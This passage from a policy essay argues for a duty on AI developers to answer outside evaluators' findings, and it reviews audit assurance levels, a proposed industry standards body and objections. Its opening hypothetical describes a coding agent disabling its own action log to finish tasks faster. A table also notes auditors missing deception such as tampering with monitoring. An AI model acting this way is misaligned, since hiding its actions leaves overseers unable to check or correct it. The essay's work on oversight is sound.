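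### One finding under two systems

In a hypothetical example, an outside evaluator finds twelve days before a coding agent's launch that in 8 of 200 test runs (4%) the agent switches off the log of its own actions to finish faster. The table shows how the finding would be handled under a typical voluntary process and under a regime that combines GovAI's roles with fixed deadlines, which are also hypothetical.

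| Day | Voluntary process | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator emails its contact on the safety team | The evaluator reports to the named senior employee |
| 5 | The contact raises it with the launch team, which considers 4% low | The senior employee rates it serious and removes the agent's permission to change its logs |
| 12 | The company launches the agent, and the system card mentions outside testing | The company launches the agent with the restriction in place |
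| 30 | No reply is due | The company publishes its answer, with a date for retraining |
| 90 | The evaluator's access has ended | The evaluator tests the retrained agent on old and new tasks |
| 120 | A new model replaces the agent, and outsiders don't know whether it has the same fault | The evaluator publishes the results, and the board takes up anything unresolved |

Suppose customers give the agent 1,000 tasks a day and it behaves as it did in the tests. Under the voluntary process, it would hide its actions in about 4,320 tasks before its replacement arrives:

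1,000 × 0.04 × (120 − 12) = 4,320

If the restriction works, the number would be close to zero. Almost all of the benefit comes from the decision on day 5, not from the published answer. A 90-day deadline borrowed from aviation, with no earlier decision, would allow about 3,120 such tasks before the company had to reply. An AI regime therefore needs a quick decision on temporary safeguards, followed by a slower, fuller answer.

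The company might also refuse to retrain the agent. It could say that a separate monitor raises an alarm whenever the agent stops logging. That may be a good answer, and the evaluator could test it, but if the company doesn't answer, the evaluator has nothing to test. Even if the company retrained the agent and it never switched off its log in 200 new runs, it could still do so in as many as about 1.5% of runs.

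### Assurance levels and compliance reviews

A company is more likely to take a finding seriously if it knows how much work went into it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be and what the auditor could still have missed. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates, given below, are very rough.

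| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can catch | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides |
| 2: moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in systems they didn't sample; secret training runs |
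| 3: high | Years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

At the first level, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. At the second, the auditor relies on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, and checks that the model it is examining is the one customers use. The fourth level is meant for situations such as a treaty between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

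In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level achievable immediately and expected the second to be ready by mid-2026. They thought the top two might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommended the first level for every frontier developer and soon the second for the leading ones. Several of them work for evaluators that could carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in the proposal. Still, the prices look modest next to the $400,000 of computing credits used in the Hugging Face investigation.

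The levels are particularly useful for interpreting favorable audit results. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still be wrong about the company. The auditor may examine the best-behaved product while a riskier internal model goes unchecked, or the company may loosen a filter after the audit ends. They therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

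An assurance level doesn't oblige anyone to answer a finding. Brundage and colleagues look partly to customers and insurers for that obligation. A government could refuse to buy AI from a company without an audit, and could require its suppliers to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Unlike a duty to write a letter, either would give a company a commercial reason to deal with a finding.

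Compliance reviews, such as the audits Illinois will require from 2028, could also help, even though they don't judge whether a company's own rules are good. If a developer committed in its framework to answering every serious finding within 30 days, the auditor would have to check whether it had met that deadline. Legislators in other states could get much the same effect by requiring every framework to include such a deadline, without writing technical standards themselves.

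### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single American body to test frontier models. It would be patterned on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Formal requirements could follow once the tests had been shown to work. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year.

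Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) adds that the leading AI companies would pay for the proposed body, and that its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it discovered major risks.

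That last power is the most valuable part of the proposal because a company would find it far easier to hold back a model if its rivals had to wait too. A shared body could also spare developers from answering several evaluators about the same flaw, and check whether a flaw in one company's model appears in other companies' models.

The 30-day deadline looks too short. UK AISI's first two tiers of tests can together take up to four weeks, so the deadline would arrive at about the time the most thorough tests were starting, leaving no time to fix anything. A body that received checkpoints during training could avoid this.

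The leaders of the three largest developers disagree about how much power to give a regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei would prefer something like the FAA, a federal agency able to block a release from its first day. Sam Altman favours a US-led international forum modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear watchdog. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body. Elon Musk suggested that companies test one another's models, including Chinese ones. Rivals would have the skill to do this and little reason to be lenient, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate the flaws they found.

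An agency with Amodei's blocking power could force a company to answer, which a voluntary body like Hassabis's couldn't do. But Congress would have to create the agency, while the companies could start the voluntary body themselves. The main danger is that they would then cite it as an argument against anything stronger. Legislators could reduce that danger by setting an end date for the voluntary stage.

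### Costs and objections

Writing replies would not be a great burden at present. The 179 significant findings in the Belfer Center study appeared over 42 months, or about four a month for all developers together. The number would rise if companies had to answer, because evaluators would have more reason to file reports. Even then, the repairs and delays that a serious answer might require would burden companies more than writing the replies.

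#### Box-ticking

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's list includes a requirement to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities, without which an evaluation can become "a checkbox exercise". New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but it appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

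A duty to respond could easily fail in the same way if a company could satisfy it with a general statement that it takes safety seriously. To prevent this, the rule would have to require a specific change, a date and a way of testing the result, or reasons for doing nothing. CDT also warns that a badly designed system could protect companies more than the public. For example, a company facing a lawsuit might cite its prompt replies as evidence that it had been careful.

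#### Leaks

Companies have good reason to worry that a published reply could alert attackers to an unfixed vulnerability, and that giving evaluators deeper access could expose more secrets to theft. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, draws on advice from 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, and sets out the risks of different kinds of access and ways to reduce them.

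The risk of leaks is a reason to delay publishing some details, but not to withhold a reply altogether, since a company can send the full version to its board or a regulator and publish a shorter one. Software developers handle security flaws similarly, keeping the details private until they have had time to issue a fix.

#### Delay

Evaluators make mistakes, and a false alarm could hold up a useful product, especially if any report can stop a launch. The risk is much smaller if the company's first duty is only to decide on a temporary safeguard, as in the example above, and it can lift that safeguard once it has shown the finding to be wrong.

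Speed also matters, because a company can replace a model in the time the FAA takes to answer a letter. Under a slow regime, companies would write careful replies about models they had already replaced.

#### Capture

A body that depends on industry funding may come to adopt the industry's views, and Hassabis's proposal has this problem from the start. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that some existing evaluators have it too.

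Today a company can ignore a serious finding with few consequences, so it has little need to influence how the evaluator describes it. Under a duty to respond, where a "serious" rating triggered a deadline and a report to the board, companies would have much more reason to argue for "moderate". Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could compare ratings across evaluators and investigate any whose findings were suspiciously mild.

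#### Fewer invitations

A duty to respond that applied only to companies that admit evaluators would put those companies at a disadvantage. A developer could avoid the duty by refusing access, and the most secretive companies would have the fewest findings to answer. The NTSB doesn't have this problem because airlines can't refuse an investigation. For AI, legislators would need to combine the duty to respond with a duty to admit evaluators, or at least apply it equally to findings that outsiders make with an ordinary customer account.
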